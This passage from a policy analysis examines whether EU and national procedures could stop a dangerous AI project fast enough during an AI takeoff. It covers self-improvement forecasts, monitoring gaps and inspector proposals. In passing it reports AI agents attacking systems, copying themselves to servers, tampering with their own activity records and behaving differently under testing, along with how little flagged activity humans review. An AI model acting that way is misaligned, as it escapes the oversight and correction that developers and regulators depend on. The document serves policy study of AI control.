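European authorities would have the least power over a model that a foreign company trains abroad and uses only internally or sells only elsewhere. The EU would learn about the danger from the company, its home government or the press, or when the model attacked something in Europe. In September 2026, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen promised to work with Canada, the United Kingdom and other partners on early warning and model evaluation, according to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026). Early warning would be most useful in this case, but the EU could do little with it except prepare its defences and ask the company's home government to act.

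If the model's agents reached European computers, national authorities could order the affected systems disconnected, and police could seize servers the agents had copied themselves to. These steps might come within a day or so because they need no cooperation from the developer. They would protect potential victims but would not stop the project. Even if the AI Act applied, the Commission would have no sales to ban and probably no European assets to collect a fine from.

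### How willing European leaders are

Von der Leyen has spoken more strongly in favour of slowing AI development than most heads of government. In her State of the Union address on 16 September 2026, she said that chief executives of the most advanced companies wanted to slow down work on self-improving models. "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too," she added, according to Business Standard's *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026). This put her at odds with US President Donald Trump, who had dismissed the alarm over AI safety.

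Von der Leyen promised only to invite the leading developers to discuss how the EU could support their own efforts, and she gave no date and named no companies. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union* that the Commission already had enforcement powers over those developers' models. It had held those powers for 45 days when she spoke, but had not yet sent its specific questions about the agent incidents. She seems to have been supporting a slowdown that the companies organise themselves.

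Von der Leyen also said in the speech that Europe could gain the most from AI without developing the most advanced models, a major shift from her position in 2025, according to Soares and Jahangir (2026), in *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means for Europe’s Tech*. This might make a stop order easier, because Europe loses less by stopping an advanced project if it has few of its own. But its companies would then depend on foreign models, so an order against one of those models could disrupt many companies at once. Members of the European Parliament were divided over the speech, and sceptics noted that most leading developers are outside Europe, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026).

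The Dublin meeting was the first that EU leaders had devoted to AI. They heard from Mensch and from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist who warns that AI could escape human control. Nobody had expected major decisions. Von der Leyen called for faster use of AI and said Europe's technological independence would require at least €500 billion in investment.

Finland and Estonia asked for EU-level arrangements to deal with serious AI incidents, according to *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), an article in the Greek business newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. In October, Hungary had proposed a network of national contact points in case a company loses control of its models, along with a pool of independent evaluators who already have security clearance. These are small, practical steps. The evaluators in particular could save time, because officials would not have to find and vet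 experts during an attack.

Other leaders showed less interest. The Latvian prime minister said on arrival that there were "much more important things", and the discussion soon turned to Ukraine peace talks, Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reports, citing Politico. A senior EU official admitted that the leaders were not experts on AI. They plan to return to the subject on 5 February 2027 (InfoCom, *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI*, 2026), 84 days after Dublin.

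Governments may become less willing to act against AI projects as Europe builds its own AI industry. Germany wants to help create at least three leading European AI laboratories by 2030, according to DCNews' *CEO-ul unei companii AI avertizează*. If it succeeds, the German government will have the same reason to protect a local developer that the French government has now.

Dependence on American technology works in a similar way. A Microsoft outage disrupted the EU's own institutions on the Thursday and Friday of the Dublin meeting. It was apparently an accident, but the US directive in June had already shown that Washington can cut off access on purpose. A Commission president considering an order against an American company would have to weigh how the United States might retaliate. No European leader has publicly given this as a reason for restraint, so its influence can only be inferred.

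### Brussels or the capitals

The best argument for the Commission is the size of the market it controls. A single Commission decision covers 27 countries, and foreign developers that want European customers have a reason to comply even if their computers are outside the EU. OpenAI accepted most of the Garante's conditions to regain access to Italy, and access to the whole EU is worth far more. The Commission is also less attached to Mistral than the French government is, or at least has 26 other governments to consider.

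The threat of losing the EU market might not stop a company that believes it is about to build a far more powerful model. The company might give up European sales for a few months to finish the model, since it would still have its chips.

A national government might move first because a prime minister can decide in an afternoon and have police at the site that evening. The government does not have to show that a model falls under the AI Act, and it can stop the computation itself, which matters most when a model is still in training. But this route depends entirely on one government. If the company is Mistral, that would be the French government, which also has the most to lose from stopping the project.

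A national government would therefore probably issue the first order in all four situations after an attack. The Commission is more likely to go first when the danger builds up slowly, the model is on sale across the EU and no country has suffered much more than the others. It could also go first if a company warned it directly, as AstraZeneca did in 2021. After a warning about a model in training, quite possibly neither the Commission nor a national government would act.

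### A national order followed by an EU one

The host government could also stop the computers first, and the Commission could then bar the company from offering the model anywhere in the EU. EASA similarly extended national groundings of the 737 MAX to the whole of Europe on the same day. But in the WhatsApp case, 169 days passed between the Italian order and the European one.

For AI, the interval would probably be two to six weeks, and the national order would have to last that long. This could be a problem in France, because the Conseil d'État allows a total block only until officials can put a milder measure in place. The government would have to show that nothing milder would be enough, which becomes harder once the attack has stopped.

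But a national order could help the Commission act faster. After the summer's incidents, the Commission had to rely on what OpenAI and Anthropic chose to tell it. If police had already secured a data centre's records and national law let them share those records, the Commission could base its preliminary finding on them. Its staff could also work alongside national investigators from the first day, as Commission staff did with the Single Resolution Board before the sale of Banco Popular.

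If the AI Act did not cover the project, the Council could extend the national order through a regulation under Article 122. This would probably take at least two weeks from the Commission's proposal. France could not block the regulation alone, but other governments might demand something in return for their votes. They are already arguing over money for AI, and a dispute over the EU budget has stalled a plan for seven large AI computing centres, according to The Indian Express' *EU leaders seek to tackle challenges at first ever AI summit*.

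The company would probably argue that only the Commission may enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and that the government was using the national order to get around this. The government would have a stronger case if its order relied on public safety or criminal law and did not mention the AI Act. The Commission could help by stating publicly that it did not object, much as it let the Italian competition authority finish its case against Meta.

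## Whether these procedures are fast enough for an AI takeoff

A takeoff is a period in which AI capabilities rise much faster than before, usually because AI systems are doing AI research. European authorities would then have to act on two timescales. Capabilities would grow over weeks or months, so a delayed order to stop might arrive after the company had built a stronger model. A single incident, such as AI agents breaking into hospital computers, can be over in hours or days. A procedure that takes a week might therefore be fast enough to keep up with capability growth but too slow to stop an incident.

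### How AI research could speed itself up

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which better AI systems act like a larger and faster research staff, which then builds still better systems. The paper's many authors include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The paper estimates that once AI reaches expert level at research, at today's running costs, one leading company's computers could do the work of at least a few million top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

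More researchers do not guarantee faster progress, because researchers find the easy ideas first. Economists measure this with the returns to research effort, or *r*. Each improvement makes the next one come sooner if *r* is above 1, while progress gradually slows if it is below 1. Chan and colleagues take central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from earlier work on three areas of AI research. With those values, the quality of AI software first doubles in 4.5 months, and each further doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. About a year and a half after AI has taken over all AI research, progress would be ten times as fast as today, and a doubling would take roughly two weeks.

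This result assumes that *r* stays constant and that nothing else slows progress. The uncertainty ranges for two of the three research areas extend below 1. The estimates also come from years in which computing power grew very quickly, so some of the measured software gains may have come from more chips. And if experiments need more computing power as models grow, software improvements alone could not produce an explosion. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this last point mixed.

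Forethought, a research group, did much of the earlier work on this question. Its researchers Eth and Davidson studied whether better software could drive the acceleration without more chips. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which cites their work, past software progress does not appear to speed itself up without help from AI researchers. The dispute is therefore about how much AI systems add to research.

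Cunningham and colleagues think AI systems do not yet add enough to research for AI progress to accelerate by itself. In their model, that happens only if three numbers multiplied together exceed 1. These are the effect of extra research on algorithms, which they put at about 1, the effect of better algorithms on AI capabilities, which they put at about 6.5, and the effect of better AI on research. The last number must therefore be at least 0.15, which means each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many AI tests, would have to make research at least 15% more productive.

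Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual gain at 9% per point on the index. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive after the index rose 16 points, which is about what 9% per point compounds to. The researchers believe the engineers very likely overstated the benefit, so the true figure could be lower. But they also think it has been rising, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

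### When it might start and how long it might last

Forecasts of when an AI takeoff will happen differ by years and change often. Clark's *Automating AI Research* (2026) gives a chance of at least 60% that AI could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. One of the group's forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, then moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months, according to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

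His colleague Eli Lifland gives a 30% chance that a takeoff takes less than a year and a 60% chance that it takes less than three. He measures from the point when AI can replace a leading company's whole coding staff to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at almost every mental task. In the group's model, the fastest takeoffs require AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing good experiments, to improve faster than good ideas become harder to find. Forethought's Davidson and Houlden instead looked mainly at how quickly AI systems have become cheaper to run or train for the same performance. The AI Futures Project says that many of the values in its model are intuitive guesses.

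Others expect much slower progress. In a 2025 pilot study by METR, which measures AI abilities, experts gave a median chance of 20% that growth in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, who have a strong record of accurate predictions, gave 8%. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date for human-level AI was 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition, but that survey predates most of the recent progress in automated coding.

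Practical obstacles could also slow a takeoff. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth can become truly explosive only if the time needed for each round of improvement shrinks rapidly towards zero. A company might avoid long training runs by repeatedly improving an existing model, but nobody knows how far that method can go. Local opposition also stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

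If the central estimate from Chan and colleagues is right, European lawmakers would have some time to act even after a takeoff began. One year after full automation, progress would be almost three times as fast as today, and about five months later it would be ten times as fast. The EU's urgent legislative procedure took 1.7 months on average in the last parliamentary term, so a law could come into force before progress was at its fastest. But the Commission would have to notice the acceleration early, and governments would have to agree on how to respond.

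### How far AI moves while officials decide

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it would take a skilled person, that an AI system completes successfully half the time. Chan and colleagues report that the horizon has doubled about every three months since 2024. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report by the AI safety group Apollo Research, gives a doubling time of roughly four months for capabilities. The table uses the slower figure, 122 days. At that rate, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(T/122) during a procedure of T days. The last column shows a hypothetical case in which growth is ten times faster.

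| Procedure | Days | Growth factor at a 122-day doubling | Growth factor if ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok block in New Caledonia | 1 | 1.01 | 1.06 |
| Vaccine export authorisation | 8 | 1.05 | 1.6 |
| Energy revenue cap, from proposal to adoption | 22 | 1.13 | 3.5 |
| Italian order on WhatsApp | 68 | 1.5 | 48 |
| Agent incidents, still no order | 146 | 2.3 | about 4,000 |

At the current pace, AI models would become only slightly more capable in the three weeks the Commission might take over an order. A delay of 146 days, the time since the attack on Hugging Face, is more worrying because the horizon would more than double. In the hypothetical case, capabilities would jump sharply even during the vaccine procedure, and officials who needed five months would face a completely different technology.

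The horizon may already be growing faster than the rate in the middle column. Pistillo and colleagues report that METR found Anthropic's models were recently improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025. If the horizon doubled every 61 days, it would grow about fivefold in 146 days.

The time horizon is only a proxy for danger, because it measures the length of the tasks AI can complete, mostly in software, and not how much harm AI can do. A small improvement might let a model escape its developer's control, while a much larger one might only make it better at routine programming. Cunningham and colleagues also think AI may improve quickly at tasks with clear scores, such as coding and mathematics, long before it improves as much at messier work. The figure of 4,000 should not be taken literally, since it would turn an eight-hour task into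 one of about 16 working years, far beyond anything METR can test.

The table also assumes that the company keeps improving its models until the order arrives. If it pauses voluntarily, as OpenAI did in August, a slow procedure matters less. An order against one company doesn't slow its competitors, so it might have to cover all of them to limit growth in general.

### Incidents that end before an order arrives

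The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face lasted at most three days. Only a few of the past orders, such as the TikTok block and the aircraft grounding, came faster than that. The agents carried out roughly 17,600 actions, or about four a minute if spread over three full days. At that rate, they would have carried out more than 300 in the 77 minutes that the Commission took to approve the sale of Banco Popular.

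Within the first few hours, a public authority can do little that requires a formal decision, but it can telephone the developer, ask a data centre to disconnect certain machines and tell likely victims to take their systems offline. These steps work if the people contacted cooperate, and most of them probably would during a visible attack. An order helps mainly if someone refuses, or if the data centre wants legal protection for cutting off a customer.

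In the first minutes, only the company's own technical controls are fast enough, but the law can require those controls in advance. Chan and colleagues suggest running certain tests of AI research systems on isolated networks, such as ones with no physical link to the internet. The July attack showed that a software barrier alone is not enough. A physical barrier is harder to cross, but it would slow the work, since agents often need outside software and data. Companies would probably resist it for anything beyond the riskiest tests.

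### Finding out takes time too

An authority cannot act on an incident until it knows about it. OpenAI took nine days to trace the July attack to its own agents, so even an official with a signed order ready would have been a week late. The RubyGems incident happened in May but did not become known until September.

Detection is not always the slowest step. The Commission knew about the July attack during the 96 days it took to send specific questions, so better detection would not have shortened that delay. But if authorities learn to decide within a day or two, detection will take up most of the remaining time.

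Staff at AI companies review only a small part of what their agents do. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week as potentially harmful, and people review about 50 of them, according to Pistillo and colleagues. The monitors flag one or two records in every thousand, so people look at about one record in a million. OpenAI's reporting implies that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its coding agents' records received further review. Selective review can still work if the monitors pick out the right cases, but if they miss something, a person is very unlikely to find it by chance.

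Testing may not reveal the problem either. Models increasingly detect tests and behave differently during them. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard tests recently failed to distinguish production models from models that researchers had trained to misbehave. So the Commission could use its power under Article 92 of the AI Act to demand access to a model, evaluate it, and still miss the danger. In July, OpenAI's agents also tried to tamper with their own records, so investigators cannot fully rely on such records.

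A takeoff could begin without any incident to report. The first signs would appear inside AI companies, because they use their newest models internally before releasing them. Anthropic has said that the share of its AI research led by its model Claude rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, but it published this voluntarily. Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting rules, including the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, either do not properly cover internal research or do not say which figures companies must report.

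The most useful figures would be the share of research that AI does, how quickly algorithms improve, and how companies divide their spending between staff, experiments and AI labour. The Commission could arguably request them now under Article 91, at least from companies that sell models in the EU. This might be the easiest way to gain time, because it needs no new law and doesn't interrupt anyone's work. Companies would object that such figures are among their most valuable secrets, and a leak from Brussels could help their competitors.

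### Ways to decide faster

Some proposals would let authorities skip part of the decision. A law could give the Commission emergency powers automatically once AI did more than a certain share of a company's research. The EU's gas price cap was similarly designed to take effect at a fixed price. But gas prices are public, whereas the company itself would measure how much research its AI does and could stay below the limit by counting differently. Chan and colleagues admit that it is hard to define when an intelligence explosion begins.

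The limit would also be hard to set. Cunningham and colleagues stress that the data behind their 15% figure are very uncertain, and a wrong limit could halt harmless work or take effect too late. It would be safer if crossing the limit gave officials the right to inspect the company and order a short pause, rather than stopping the project automatically, because a mistake would then delay work by a few days.

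Officials could also draft orders before they need them. Pistillo and colleagues list contingency plans and emergency orders among the ideas already under discussion. Drafting ahead would save little writing time, since the first orders against ChatGPT and the 737 MAX were only two pages each. It would help more with the legal basis, which is still in dispute for interim measures under the AI Act. Lawyers could work out most of the legal argument in advance and leave blanks for the model, the danger and the end date. But officials might fill in the blanks without examining the case properly, which would give the company a good argument in court.

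The EU could copy the 24-hour rule for failing banks. A panel of experts or a national authority would propose a stop, and the Commission would have a day to approve it or object. The deadline would prevent months of questions like those that followed the July attack. But it would not give the Commission the kind of facts it already had about Banco Popular, so the Commission might object to stopping an unfamiliar AI model only because it could not judge the danger in time. A full day is also too long to wait when an attack is already under way.

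Chan and colleagues recommend war games that simulate an intelligence explosion. They cite several earlier exercises, including a "cyber surprise" scenario by the American research organisation RAND. Officials can use a rehearsal to find out who may sign an order at night, whether they can reach the data centre, and whether any ministry wrongly assumes that another is in charge. A rehearsal might have helped the Commission in the WhatsApp case, because it had little experience with interim measures. Exercises are cheap, but they can create false confidence because the organisers usually supply the facts. A useful exercise would begin with a confusing company report and leave the players to discover that half of it was wrong.

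Placing inspectors inside the companies could shorten the time to detection most. Chan and colleagues compare this with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps inspectors at nuclear plants, and with an American banking supervisor. An inspector at OpenAI in July could have told the European Commission as soon as staff suspected the company's own agents. An inspector who knew the company well could also help officials judge the danger, which the AI Office now has to do from outside.

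But inspectors would face the same volume of activity as the company's staff. Anthropic's figures imply 50 to 100 million records a week, so inspectors would also need AI to search them, and nobody yet knows how to make such oversight reliable. Inspectors might also grow too close to the people they supervise. For the EU, the bigger problem is that most leading companies work mainly in the United States. The EU could make access a condition for selling in Europe, but the US government might object to foreign officials in the country's most sensitive laboratories. Hungary's proposed pool of security-cleared evaluators could be a first step for projects in Europe.

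Governments could save more time by agreeing in advance with data centre operators on how to pause a particular AI workload, which Chan and colleagues also suggest. The police would then not have to work out during an attack which machines to switch off. However, the paper warns that a government could use badly designed rules to slow every company except a favoured one. For example, a French government that could pause any workload in the country might use that power only against Mistral's competitors. A quick review by a court or the Commission after the pause starts would reduce this risk without delaying the pause.

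### Making companies wait instead

All these proposals would speed up a stop order, but the EU could also require companies to get permission before they continue development. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider safety conditions for further development, or limits on how much capabilities may rise within a given period. If companies needed permission, a slow decision would delay the company instead of prolonging the danger, as with the vaccine export scheme.

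This would suit a takeoff better than any emergency procedure, because officials would not have to act faster than the company. But slow officials could hold back useful medicines and products along with dangerous models, and a company could move its training to a country without such rules. The EU would still need a reliable way to measure capabilities, and inspectors to check that nobody trained a model in secret.

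It would also need a new law, since the AI Act largely exempts research and development. At the recent average of 20 months, a law proposed in January 2027 would be signed around September 2028. As of early 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding was a few months before that. Chan and colleagues cite some tentative extrapolations suggesting that AI could complete research projects that take people months, also a few months before the law would be signed.
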